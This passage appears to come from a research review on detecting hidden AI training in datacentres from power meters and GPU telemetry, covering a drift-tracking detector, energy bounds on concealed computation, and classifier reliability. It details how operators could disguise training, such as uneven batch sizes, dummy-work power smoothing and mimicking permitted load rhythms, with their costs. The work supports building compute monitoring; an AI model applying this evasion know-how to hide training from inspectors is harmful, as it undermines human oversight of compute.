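The simulation uses the model of training from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which studied whether AI datacentres could make power grids oscillate. Each training step alternates between computing at high power and exchanging results at lower power. The GPUs wait for each other, so their power use rises and falls together across the cluster. In the model, the high-power phase takes 55–80% of each step, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. Real swings can be larger. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load within a fraction of a second, every few seconds.

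Ko and Zhu set the rhythm at 0.5 to 1.5 steps a second because grid monitoring reports had linked AI datacentres to oscillations near one cycle a second (1 Hz). *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a slower range, from once a second to once every tens of seconds. Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, report that a year of grid recordings by the US power company Dominion showed a workload cycle of about 0.4 Hz, or one every 2.5 seconds.

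The rhythm also drifts. Small random differences between steps average out, but some changes last. Each step finishes only when the slowest GPU does, so one overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of percent, for anything from tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over a day shift the speed by another 1–2%. A test for a peak at one fixed frequency can therefore miss a run whose rhythm has drifted.

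Ko and Zhu didn't model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own model of its power draw. It combines a constant load, random fluctuations for decode and short pulses for prefill, with no regular rhythm. The simulated site also runs eight small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background. The detector must classify the main job, which accounts for 90% of peak power, as training or inference.

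### How the tracker follows the rhythm

The detector uses the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely path through a series of noisy measurements. Researchers have used it to follow drifting tones in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves.

Kimpson and colleagues cut each five-minute trace into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, they measured how strongly power fluctuated in 23 narrow frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. The contrast of a bin is

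L_kj = ln(S_kj) − ln(M_j)

Here S_kj is the strength of the fluctuations in bin k during frame j, and M_j is the median strength across the bins in that frame. A contrast of 3 means a bin is about 20 times as strong as the median. Dividing by the median keeps a general rise in power from looking like a rhythm.

The tracker then looks for a path that picks one bin in each frame. Its score is

V = (1/N) × max[Σ L_kj − λ Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)|]

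N is the number of frames, and k_j is the bin that the path occupies in frame j. The first sum adds the contrasts along the path. The second counts how many bins the path moves between frames, and λ, which the researchers set to 1, is the penalty for each bin. "Max" means the highest value over all possible paths. A real rhythm drifts slowly, so its path gets a much smaller penalty than one that follows random peaks from bin to bin.

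This invented example has three frames and shows three of the bins. The best path through each set of values is in bold.

| Frequency | Training, frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Inference, frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8750 Hz | **3.0** | 0.4 | 0.1 | **1.2** | **−0.2** | **1.3** |
| 0.9375 Hz | 0.5 | **2.8** | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 1.0000 Hz | 0.2 | 0.3 | **2.6** | −0.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

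For training, the best path moves up one bin twice and scores (3.0 + 2.8 + 2.6 − 2) / 3 = 2.13. Staying at 0.9375 Hz would score 1.30. For inference, staying at 0.8750 Hz scores 0.77, which is better than following the strongest value in each frame. That path moves up two bins and back again, and scores (1.2 + 1.1 + 1.3 − 4) / 3 = −0.13.

In the study, the tracker reported training when V exceeded about 0.91, a threshold that 1% of the simulated inference traces passed.

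### Detection of open training and the meter it needs

When the operator did not try to hide training, the tracker detected at least 96% of training traces at a 1% false-alarm rate. It detected all 200 when the rhythm's frequency wandered by 0.4 Hz (one standard deviation) and 96% when it wandered by 1.5 Hz. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it wandered by 0.4 Hz. An idealised test that used the average spectrum of each kind of work detected every trace, so a better detector could improve on the tracker by at most four percentage points in these cases.

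The researchers set the threshold so that 2 of 200 inference traces passed it, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of roughly 0.3–3.6%. Even a 1% rate would mean about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute windows.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, and each reading can average over at most half a second. If a reading averages over τ seconds, a swing at frequency f shrinks to this fraction of its real size:

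|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

When a run takes one step per second, half-second averages preserve 64% of the swing, and one-second averages remove it completely because each reading covers a whole step. In the simulations, detection fell to 32% with one-second averages and to 33% with one reading per second.

Two readings a second can correctly capture only rhythms up to 1 Hz. A faster rhythm appears at the wrong frequency, so 1.3 Hz looks like 0.7 Hz. The tracker can use this false signal because it only needs a rhythm somewhere in its range. Some meters filter out false frequencies and would need to take about 3.4 readings a second.

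This specification is modest, but many existing systems don't meet it. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) notes that commercial electricity meters usually log one value every 15 minutes. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that polls critical equipment as often as every three seconds.

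### What hiding costs

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated eight ways to disguise the rhythm, including changing the timing of training steps or the shape of the power swings, and mixing training with other work. In 43 of the 46 settings, the tracker detected at least 95% of five-minute windows. Adding random idle time hid at most 24% of windows, and the setting that hid that many made training take 2.6 times as long.

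The exception was making the amount of work in each step very uneven. One version hid 55% of windows and another hid 73%, without reducing the amount of data the GPUs processed per second. But the model learned less from the same data. Each step calculates one update from several small batches of examples, and adding more batches to a step brings diminishing returns. A common approximation is that an update from B batches makes this share of the progress of a perfect update:

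B / (B + B_noise)

B_noise measures how much updates vary with the examples used, and was about 14 in the researchers' test model. At that value, a step with 8 batches makes 36% of the possible progress, or 4.5% per batch, while a step with 64 batches makes 82%, or only 1.3% per batch.

To measure how much extra computation the disguise required, the researchers trained a language model with 30 million parameters. The version that hid 55% of windows needed 267% more computation to reach the same loss (the model's prediction error), while the version that hid 73% needed 93% more. An operator would presumably choose the second, which needs less computation and is harder to detect. Its extra computation fell to 81% when the researchers tuned the training settings separately for honest and disguised runs.

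The extra computation could also be smaller for a large model. Under the same approximation, the first version requires 184% more computation if B_noise equals the normal number of batches per step, but 53% more if B_noise is 16 times that number. The researchers leave open whether their results hold for the largest models.

Training a large model takes weeks or months, which gives an inspector many chances to detect it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 day-long runs of each uneven version and combined the evidence from successive windows. For each window, they calculated p, roughly the share of 5,000 inference windows that scored at least as high, and converted it to

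e = 1 / (2√p)

The monitor multiplies these values and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window with p = 0.01 gives e = 5, so five such windows in a row would trigger the alarm. A window with p = 0.5 gives e = 0.71, which lowers the product.

The monitor detected every run of the first version within six hours. It detected 44% of runs of the second version within an hour and 87% within a day. It raised a false alarm on 3 of 2,000 simulated days without a main training job.

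Waiting longer would have caught few of the remaining 13%, because in 25 of those 26 runs the evidence didn't grow over time. Detection also depended on the speed of the steps, so an operator who knew which speeds were hardest to detect might escape more than 13% of the time.

### How far to trust the simulation

All these results come from synthetic power data. Ko and Zhu took their settings for training from published measurements and found that the simulated traces resembled public recordings, but they had no facility data for an exact comparison. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) does use real traces from large-scale training. Cheerla and Yogarathnam reviewed 160 documents on how datacentres affect the grid. They found no model of a specific facility that anyone had validated against a measured disturbance it wasn't fitted to.

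Parshall ran a test on partly real data, made by adding power recorded from real training jobs to recordings from the Caltech campus and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The jobs ran on 8 or 16 GPUs, and their steps took 10–16 seconds, too slow for the range Kimpson and colleagues' tracker searches. Parshall therefore used a different detector, which scored each hour by the strength of slow, regular pulses.

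Detection depended heavily on the wiring. Most commercial buildings receive power through three live wires. The detector found a job in nearly every hour in most tests when the job drew all its power from one wire, but it often could not distinguish the job from the building's other loads when the job drew equally from all three.

False alarms also depended on the background. In 3 of 18 single-wire tests, they were 7–13 times as frequent as intended because the other loads changed from week to week. A textbook formula for the threshold did much worse at Berkeley, where it predicted false alarms in about 0.12 of 120 hours but they occurred in 37 to 110. The background contained no known AI inference, so these tests don't show whether the detector could separate training from inference. But they suggest that a 1% false-alarm rate from a simulation could be badly wrong at a real site.

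Kimpson and colleagues reply that an inspector could set the threshold using the site's own recordings. The inspector would then have to make sure nobody was training during those recordings. They also say the tracker could use longer frames to search for slower steps. An operator who deliberately slowed the steps would have to put more batches into each one, which can make learning less efficient.

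### Power smoothing

Kimpson and colleagues simulated little of the equipment that smooths a site's power. They modelled a power supply that suppresses fluctuations in a limited range of frequencies, but not a battery large enough to flatten the power completely. When the power supply removed 90–100% of the fluctuation around 1.0–1.2 Hz, detection fell to 45–63%.

Large sites have reasons to smooth their power use even if they have nothing to hide. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, the US utility Southern Company limits a site's power oscillations between 0.1 and 5 Hz to 10 MW. Ardestani and colleagues describe smoothing software for a 150 MW Meta datacentre with 83,000 GPUs. The software runs dummy calculations whenever the real work leaves a GPU partly idle. They report that it completely removed the power pulses caused by training on a region-scale cluster and slowed the work by less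 than 3%.

That adds much less overhead than the disguises in the simulation. Kimpson and colleagues simulated raising the power between bursts of computing, and their tracker still detected every run. The two results are hard to reconcile because nobody has reported running the tracker on power data from a real cluster with smoothing.

Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an inspector could get around a battery by placing the meter between it and the GPUs. A meter on the battery itself would also work, since the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. If the battery is inside the racks, the meter has to be closer to the chips than the study assumes. Neither position helps against dummy calculations, because they make the GPUs themselves draw steady power.

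Smoothing power use with dummy work may still leave traces of training. Parshall considers software that reacts each time the power drops, which leaves a brief dip before the dummy work starts. About 0.8% of the original signal would remain at the frequency of the training steps if the software reacted in 25 milliseconds, and 31% if it took one second. These are calculations for one recorded job, not measurements of smoothed training.

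### Loads that imitate training

The tracker detects a rhythm that other work can share. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that do not train a model and tested three classifiers on the traces, each using several features. Every classifier labelled at least 97% of the traces from each load as training.

| Load | What it does |
|---|---|
| Discarded updates | Carries out full training steps, then throws the results away |
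| Gradients only | Runs forward and backward passes but never updates the weights |
| Non-AI program | Alternates between heavy and light computation |
| Power controller | Makes the hardware's power rise and fall in a regular cycle |
| Periodic inference | Handles requests that arrive at regular intervals |

The researchers argue that the first load matters little, because an operator hiding real training has no reason to imitate it. The last three are more serious, since an honest operator could produce them by accident. The researchers' model of ordinary inference has no regular rhythm, but real inference in fixed batches can have one, as the recordings in *LLM-PowerTrace* show. The false-alarm rate could therefore be much higher at a site that processes requests in fixed batches.

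Kimpson and colleagues propose that each site keep a list of the rhythms that come from its hardware, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. They acknowledge that an operator who knew the list could adjust training so that its rhythm matched one on the list. They also expect hardware rhythms to be weaker relative to those of training in a large cluster, because the power controllers on separate GPUs aren't synchronized.

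### How much computation a power trace can hide

An agreement might allow some training and limit only total computation. The tracker can't measure how large a run is, so an inspector would need another method. In a companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues asked how much undeclared work an operator could run before the total energy looked too high.

The operator declares a number of operations, but the inspector knows the energy per operation only within a range. If the declared work uses less energy than the inspector has to allow for, the operator can spend the difference on hidden work. That work also has to fit into the GPU's spare time. The smaller of these two limits gives the bound:

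β(h) = min[(h × (r_high − r_low) + ΔP/F) / r_hidden, (1 − h) × γ]

β is the largest amount of hidden work that the energy reading can't exclude, as a share of what the GPU could do at full speed in the declared number format. The declared work uses a share h of that capacity. Its energy per operation lies between r_low and r_high, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. ΔP is the uncertainty in the GPU's overhead power, F is its maximum speed in the declared format, and γ is how many times faster it can run the hidden format.

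The researchers measured these energies on an NVIDIA A100. A declared 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the values being multiplied. A hidden 8-bit operation took as little as 0.51 picojoules. Overhead power was uncertain by 41.2 watts. The A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or twice as many 8-bit ones, so γ is 2.

The worst case is h = 0.42. For each operation the GPU could perform at full speed in 16-bit format, uncertainty about the declared work leaves 0.42 × 1.09 = 0.46 picojoules to spare, and uncertainty about overhead leaves another 41.2 W / 312 trillion = 0.13 picojoules. Dividing the total of 0.59 picojoules by 0.51 gives 1.16. The time limit is also 0.58 × 2 = 1.16. An operator could therefore, in theory, hide 16% more operations than the GPU could perform at full speed in 16-bit format.

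This bound assumes that every quantity takes the value most favourable to the operator, which may not be possible in a single program. To find out how much work an operator could actually hide, the researchers ran two programs that used nearly the same total energy. One did only the declared work, with values that take a lot of energy to multiply. The other did the same number of declared operations with values that take less energy, and used the energy saved for hidden work. The largest hidden load that passed the inspector's test was 0.41 of the GPU's capacity, so the worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

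An inspector can tighten the bound by re-running the declared work on trusted hardware and measuring its energy. This measurement replaces the range of 1.09 picojoules with the difference between the two machines, which the researchers assume is about 0.05 picojoules. The worst case is then h = 0.83, where the energy limit is (0.83 × 0.05 + 0.13) / 0.51 = 0.34.

Re-running only works this well if the inspector knows the clock speed of the operator's GPU. A GPU's voltage varies with its clock speed, which could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. If the inspector doesn't know the clock speed, the bound stays near 1. The researchers say that no available method lets an inspector confirm the clock speed, though an antenna near the rack might one day do so.

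The next table shows how further assumptions would tighten the bound. Each row also includes the assumptions above it. The last column applies the bound to a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 A100s over 100 days, with a meter on each GPU.

| What the inspector can establish | Worst-case β | Operations that could be hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Energy of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 9.2 × 10²⁵ |
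| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as a tested language-model component | 0.071 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Overhead power is that of an active GPU, not a cold one | 0.059 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

For comparison, a 2023 US executive order temporarily required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. More than 10²⁶ operations could go undetected on this cluster with the energy reading alone. Re-running the declared work would bring the hidden amount just below that threshold.

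The third row makes a large difference because the hidden operations that used the least energy in the tests multiplied zeros, which is useless for training. When the researchers ran part of a real language model with 8-bit numbers, each operation used about five times as much energy. But they tested only two configurations, and another useful program might use less energy.

The bound also assumes that the declared work ran. An operator who skipped it could use all the energy meant for it on other work, so the inspector needs a separate check that it ran. The researchers took their readings from the GPU's own energy counter, but an inspector would use an external meter, which has its own errors. They haven't extended the bound to a single meter for a whole facility, where the operator could also choose how to divide the declared work among the GPUs.

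## What an accuracy figure means outside the test set

The researchers who tested these classifiers chose the workloads, set up the hardware and decided how many recordings would contain training, none of which an inspector would control. A datacentre runs programs that nobody has recorded, on machines configured differently, and hidden training may be very rare. Each of these differences can make a classifier much less reliable than it was in the test, even if the operator does nothing to evade it.

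### Workloads missing from the training data

A standard classifier always picks one of the classes it has learned. If its only classes are training and inference, it will label a weather simulation as one or the other, possibly with high confidence. Suppose a decision tree is fitted to data in which inference draws about 300 watts and training about 500. It might split at 400 watts and label everything above that as training, including a simulation at 650 watts that resembles neither class. The other trees in a random forest may well have similar splits, so nearly all of them could vote for training.

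*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) describes this problem in intrusion detection, which looks for attacks in network traffic. Researchers had published many systems that learned normal traffic and flagged anything else, but few real networks used them. The paper argues that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its examples than at finding things that don't. Normal traffic also varies enormously, and an analyst has to spend time on each false alarm. Unusual traffic isn't necessarily an attack, either. Kimpson's one-class monitor has the same limitation, since it can't distinguish undeclared non-AI work from training.

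Their paper makes its case by argument and reports no experiment, so it doesn't measure how far accuracy falls. The best measurements come from website fingerprinting, which is closely related to workload fingerprinting. The Tor network hides which websites people visit by encrypting their traffic and passing it through three volunteer-run computers called relays. An observer near the user can't read the traffic but can record how much data flows and when, then compare that trace with traces of known pages.

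In *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, Juarez, Afroz and colleagues (2014) trained classifiers to recognise 100 popular home pages, then changed one condition at a time. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time.

| Change between training and testing | Accuracy without the change | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| A second page starts loading half a second later | 77.1% | 9.8% |
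| Browser version 3.5, then 2.4.7 | 76.4% | 16.3% |
| Browser version 3.5, then 3.5.2.1 | 76.4% | 72.4% |
| Leuven, then New York | 67.0% | 8.8% |
| Singapore, then New York | 76.4% | 68.5% |

The second page lowered accuracy this much even though Juarez and colleagues accepted either page as a correct answer. The smaller losses came from switching between two nearly identical browser versions and between two data centres owned by the same company. As the pages changed over time, accuracy fell below 50% in less than ten days.

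Researchers also tested a classifier on pages that three people had visited while working. Many of these were inner pages of a site, and some belonged to sites that the classifier had never seen. Of its 400 answers for each person, 38, 56 and 3 were right.

*Online Website Fingerprinting* (Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso, 2022) was the first study to use genuine Tor traffic for this kind of test. Accuracy was above 95% when the observer monitored five popular websites but below 80% with 25. Earlier work had relied almost entirely on traffic that researchers generated themselves, according to *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* (Jansen, Wails and Johnson, 2024), which surveyed 28 datasets published since 2008.

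Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, think these results make the observer look too weak. Cherubin and colleagues recorded their training examples at the last relay, which can see a site's domain but not the page, so they had to treat all of a site's pages as one class. Shadbeh and colleagues instead ran a relay at the user's end. They recorded real users' traffic as background, without trying to identify it, and added their own visits to 103 monitored pages. When the test included ten other visits for every monitored one, the best classifier detected 92.2% of the monitored visits with a precision of 95.6%.

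The earlier failures therefore seem to have come partly from poorly matched training data, not only from a lack of information in the traffic. The newer test was still somewhat easier than real conditions, because the monitored visits came from the researchers' own automated browsers. The researchers also kept only about 1% of the background connections, mostly because the rest carried too little data to be a web page.

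The equivalent for a datacentre would be to record ordinary customers' workloads and use them as the background. None of the training-detector studies described above did this.

### Letting the classifier answer "unknown"

An open-set classifier can reject an input instead of assigning it to a known class. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025), a study of plankton images, describes the goal as identifying known classes correctly while handling classes that appear only after training. The simplest method rejects any prediction whose confidence falls below a threshold.

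Juarez and colleagues tried this. In a test with about 35,000 web pages, it cut the number of false positives from 647 to 235 without reducing the detection rate. The results for the three people's browsing were mixed:

| Person | Right answers before | Right answers after | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 31 | 362 | 108 |
| 2 | 56 | 27 | 344 | 32 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 397 | 41 |

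The classifier now declined to answer for 65–89% of the visits. Declining is better than giving a wrong answer, but an inspector using such a classifier on workloads would still have to identify each one it declined to classify. The remaining mistakes were confident ones, made when a monitored page and an unmonitored page produced similar traffic. A stricter threshold would remove more of these mistakes, but also more correct answers.

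Rejection can also fail almost completely. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) tested it on recordings of brain activity, with a classifier trained on three seizure types. The better of two common confidence scores ranked a recording of a known type above one of an unknown type 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A threshold loose enough to keep 95% of the correct answers also accepted 85% of the unknown recordings.

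That classifier was right only 55–74% of the time even on the types it knew, which made unknown types harder to reject. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* cites evidence that classifiers that are more accurate on known classes tend to be better at rejecting unknown ones. A GPU classifier with 97% accuracy might therefore be better at rejecting unknown workloads. The nearest evidence is from the Summit supercomputer, where Karimi and colleagues' classifier identified unfamiliar jobs with 82–91% accuracy.

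An average can hide large differences between classes, and most evaluations of open-set methods overlook these differences, according to *GHOST* (2025). A classifier that uses one threshold for all classes might almost never reject a chatbot's token generation as unknown, but reject most of the work of a service that reads long documents. An inspector should therefore ask for the error rate for each kind of permitted work.

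One-class methods, such as Kimpson's monitor, are trained only on permitted work, so they depend on clean and complete reference recordings. They are most practical at a site that runs a few stable workloads. At a cloud company whose customers start new programs every day, nearly every new one would set off an alarm.

### What the test set shares with the training data

Even within a closed world, a score depends on how closely the test recordings resemble those the classifier was trained on. Rahman and Tajdari's main telemetry test used 26,496 windows from 1,396 runs, or about 19 per run, and neighbouring windows shared half their readings.

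Rahman and Tajdari kept all the windows from a run together when they split their data. If they had instead divided the windows at random into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, each neighbour of a test window would have had a one-in-five chance of landing in the test part too. A test window in the middle of a run has two neighbours, so the chance of at least one being in the training data would have been 1 − 0.2², or 96%. The classifier could then have done well by memorising readings from the training data.

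Separate runs of the same workload also resemble each other, so holding out every run of a workload is a stricter test. Researchers can hold out GPU models, dates or disguises in the same way.

| Held out for testing | What the score measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random recordings | Recognising more recordings from one setup | Xiang and colleagues: 96.5% for six networks |
| Whole runs | Recognising a known workload when it runs again | Rahman and Tajdari: 100% for undisguised work |
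| Whole workloads or models | Recognising new work | Rahman and Tajdari: 97.6%; Gargiulo and Kulp: 97% |
| GPU models | Recognising work on new hardware | Rahman and Tajdari: at least 99.4%; Maia and colleagues: 61.3% on a GTX 960 |
| Later months | Recognising work after conditions have changed | Karimi and colleagues: 49% over the next three months |
| Disguises | Detecting training behind a new disguise | Rahman and Tajdari: 92.2% on average, 42.6% at worst |

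Studies test different tasks, so the fairest comparisons are within a single study. With the current probe, Gargiulo and Kulp detected 86–100% of instances of the hardest disguise when the model was new to the classifier, but 48–88% when the disguise itself was new to it. The second range matters more to an inspector because an operator can invent a new disguise.

A test split that sounds harder can give a higher score. Rahman and Tajdari got 95.1% accuracy when they trained and tested on runs from the same laptop GPU, but 100% when they trained on the other eight GPU models and tested on the laptop. The second classifier had much more training data, which included many of the same workloads on other hardware. Holding out a GPU therefore tests the effect of new hardware but provides little evidence about accuracy on new workloads.

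How the data is split into training and test sets can change which classifier scores best. Shadbeh and colleagues compared five classifiers on a standard laboratory dataset and on their own recordings. In one experiment they trained on visits from Australia and tested on visits from Canada. In another, they mixed visits from the two countries in both sets. The table shows the F1 scores of two of the classifiers.

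| Classifier | Laboratory dataset | Both countries in both sets | Trained on Australia, tested on Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Fingerprinting | 0.964 | 0.974 | 0.046 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 0.945 | 0.973 | 0.939 |

Robust Fingerprinting had the highest score of all five in the first two tests but was almost useless in the third. It relies heavily on timing, which depends on the network connection, whereas Deep Fingerprinting uses only the direction in which data travels. An observer could not have predicted this failure from the mixed test. Training on data from both countries solved the problem, so an inspector who can record at many sites should do so, and then check the result on sites that were left out of training entirely.

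Test data can also influence a classifier through its settings. A threshold can fit the recordings used to set it too closely, as the false alarms from Gargiulo and Kulp's dip rule showed. They got thresholds of 0.40, 0.32 and 0.47 for the three versions of the classifier when they used all their honest recordings, and 0.38, 0.31 and 0.43 when they used only some of them. A smaller sample usually contains fewer extreme cases, so it makes a lower threshold look safe. For the same reason, even the full set probably contains milder extremes than months of real use would.

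The strictest test changes several things at once, as real use would. Kimpson ran such a test on rebuilt versions of the published current-probe classifiers.

### When training is rare

A short formula shows how far precision falls as training becomes rarer. Let p be the share of windows that contain training, r the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Out of N windows, pN contain training, and the detector flags prN of them. The other (1 − p)N contain no training, and it flags (1 − p)fN of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

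precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

The next table uses Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate of 98.9% and false-positive rate of 3.06%, and assumes 100,000 windows.

| Share of windows with training | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59,340 | 1,224 | 98% |
| 10% | 9,890 | 2,754 | 78% |
| 1% | 989 | 3,029 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 3,057 | 3% |

About 62% of the runs in their collection contained training, so their test resembled the first row. In the last row, 97% of flags are wrong, even though the detector is the same.

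Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase precision in the last row only from 3.13% to 3.17%. Reducing false positives is far more effective. To reach 90% precision in that row, the false-positive rate would have to fall from about 1 in 33 windows to about 1 in 9,100. Few of the tests described so far included enough permitted work to confirm a rate that low.

The right value of p isn't obvious. An inspector already knows about the training a company has declared, so p should be the share of the remaining work that is hidden training. That share could be tiny or zero even at a company that develops models, where much of the work may be training.

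Ignoring the effect of p is known as the base-rate fallacy, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025) calls it a fundamental challenge for tests that include unmonitored websites. Juarez and colleagues' classifier detected 80% of visits to four monitored pages, the home pages of Google, Facebook, Wikipedia and Twitter, and wrongly flagged 2.6% of other visits. If people were equally likely to visit any of 30,000 pages, its precision would be 0.4%. In a record of real browsing, the four pages made up 3.5% of visits, and at that rate its precision was 53%.

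The more recent Tor result also depends on its base rate. Shadbeh and colleagues' scores for Deep Fingerprinting imply a false-positive rate of about 0.34%. If there were 1,000 other visits for every monitored one, instead of ten, precision would fall from 95.6% to about 21%. The observer could raise precision with a stricter threshold, but would then miss more of the monitored visits.

### Why watching for longer has limits

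An inspector doesn't have to act on a single window. If errors are independent, each flagged window multiplies the odds of training by r/f:

odds after k flags = p / (1 − p) × (r / f)^k

With the same error rates as before, each flag multiplies the odds of training by r/f, which is about 32. If training occupies 0.1% of windows, the odds start at 1 to 999. One flag raises the probability of training to 3%, two in a row to 51%, and three to 97%. An unbroken training run would still be flagged in all three windows 97% of the time. This calculation assumes that training fills either all the windows in the sequence or none of them.

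But errors often aren't independent. An inference server that handles requests in fixed batches may look like training in every window. The table shows the probability that a workload is training after one, two and three flags, if half or all of the false positives come from workloads that the detector always flags.

| Flags in a row | Independent errors | Half from workloads it always flags | All from such workloads |
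|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 51% | 6% | 3% |
| 3 | 97% | 6% | 3% |

In the last two columns, further observation adds almost nothing. Even a weak correlation limits the benefit of averaging many windows. If the errors in any two windows have a correlation of ρ, the average of k windows is only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds. If the correlation between windows is 0.1, they give about as much information as ten independent windows, and a whole year of windows would give no more.

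Rahman and Tajdari's results give a rough idea of how strongly errors cluster. They report an accuracy of 98.21% ± 0.84%, where the second number is presumably the standard deviation across five test sets of about 5,300 windows each. If every window were independent, the standard deviation would be

√(0.982 × 0.018 / 5,300)

or about 0.18 percentage points. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it was about 21 times as large as it would be for independent windows. Since each run supplied about 19 windows, this is roughly what would happen if the detector got either all of a run's windows right or all of them wrong. Five test sets are too few for a precise estimate, and differences between the sets may explain some of the spread.

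Other studies also found that errors can persist from one window to the next. One of Kimpson's rebuilt classifiers labelled every window of declared prefill as training, so waiting for three flags in a row would not have prevented any of those false alarms. Misses can persist too, as they did in nearly all the simulated day-long runs that Kimpson and colleagues' monitor failed to detect.

Longer observation removes random errors but not consistent ones. To catch consistent errors, an inspector needs a second source of evidence that fails for different reasons, such as a meter on the whole machine alongside the GPU's telemetry, or a rerun of some declared work. Measuring false alarms separately for each permitted workload also helps, because it shows before monitoring begins which workloads always set off the detector.

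### How figures change in citation

Readers often see an accuracy figure cited secondhand, without the conditions under which it was measured. For example, Gargiulo and Kulp say the telemetry detector averaged 98.2% against unfamiliar disguises. The original figure is 92.2%, or 95.2% without the two families designed with access to the classifier.

The 98.2% and the 92.2% measure different things, because the first is the share of all workloads labeled correctly, including inference and other work, and the second is the share of training that the detector caught. The detector missed an average of 7.8% of training disguised in an unfamiliar way, more than four times the 1.8% that someone relying on the citation would expect.

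The mistake is easy to make because Rahman and Tajdari mention the 98.2% and the held-out tests of disguises in the same sentence of their discussion. The wrong figure makes telemetry look better, so it doesn't favour Gargiulo and Kulp's own method.

A paper can also misstate its own result. Juarez and colleagues calculated precision for four less popular pages, which made up 0.5% of visits, and printed it as 0.13%. Their formula gives

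0.005 × 0.80 / (0.005 × 0.80 + 0.995 × 0.026) = 0.13

which is 13%. They probably added a percent sign to a number that was already a fraction. Most flags would be wrong at either value, but anyone who copied the printed figure would understate the classifier's precision a hundredfold.

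## How many studies let the observed party react

A new GPU or an unfamiliar workload can fool a detector by accident, and an operator who knows what the detector looks for can change the workload to fool it on purpose. Four studies from 2026 tested detectors against disguised training, but only one let the evader respond to the detector over repeated rounds.

### Fifteen studies compared

The table lists 15 of the studies described above, with at least one for each main way of measuring, from probes on small chips to meters for whole buildings. It includes all four 2026 studies that tested disguised training but only some of the many attack studies, so its proportions don't represent the field. A full survey would probably contain a larger share of studies in which nobody hid anything.

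| Study | Observed party | Tried to hide? | Knew the detector? | Could adjust after seeing its output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues | Owner of a microcontroller | No | No | No |
| Xiang and colleagues | Owner of a Raspberry Pi | No | No | No |
| Kurian and colleagues | Owner of an Edge TPU | No | No | No |
| Maia and colleagues | Owner of a GPU workstation | No | No | No |
| Xiao and colleagues | Owner of a desktop GPU | No | No | No |
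| Hong and colleagues | Another user of the same computer | In two extra tests | Yes | No |
| Tang and colleagues | Users of an MIT cluster | No | No | No |
| Copos and Peisert | Users of a computing cluster | No | No | No |
| Köhler and colleagues | Users of one server | No | No | No |
| Karimi and colleagues | Users of the Summit supercomputer | No | No | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Company selling access to a model | Yes, in one way | Yes | No |
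| Gargiulo and Kulp | Operator of one GPU | Yes, in four ways | Not stated | No |
| Kimpson | Operator of one GPU | Yes, in five ways | Not stated | No |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Operator of a simulated datacentre | Yes, in eight ways | Yes | Only through one redesign |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Cloud customer or hardware owner | Yes, in 20 ways | Yes, fully in round 5 | Yes |

The observed party tried to hide in 6 of the 15 studies, and 5 of those 6 date from 2026. In two of them, the researchers changed a disguise after seeing how the detector performed. Only Rahman and Tajdari gave the observed party the detector's score while the workload was running.

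In all six studies, the same researchers designed both the detector and the disguises. Kimpson came closest to an outside test by trying Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings. One classifier completely missed a hidden training run, although nobody had designed that run to defeat it.

### Why attack papers assume a passive target

Most attack papers reasonably leave out evasion because the victim doesn't know about the spy. Xiao and colleagues, for example, imagine someone posing as maintenance staff who walks along the corridor outside an AI company's office with a receiver in a backpack. A company that doesn't suspect this has no reason to hide its network by slowing it down.

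Nearly all early work assumed that the observed party would not react. In their 2021 survey of physical attacks on embedded neural networks, Méndez Real and Salvador considered only targets without side-channel protection and knew of no attack on a protected network.

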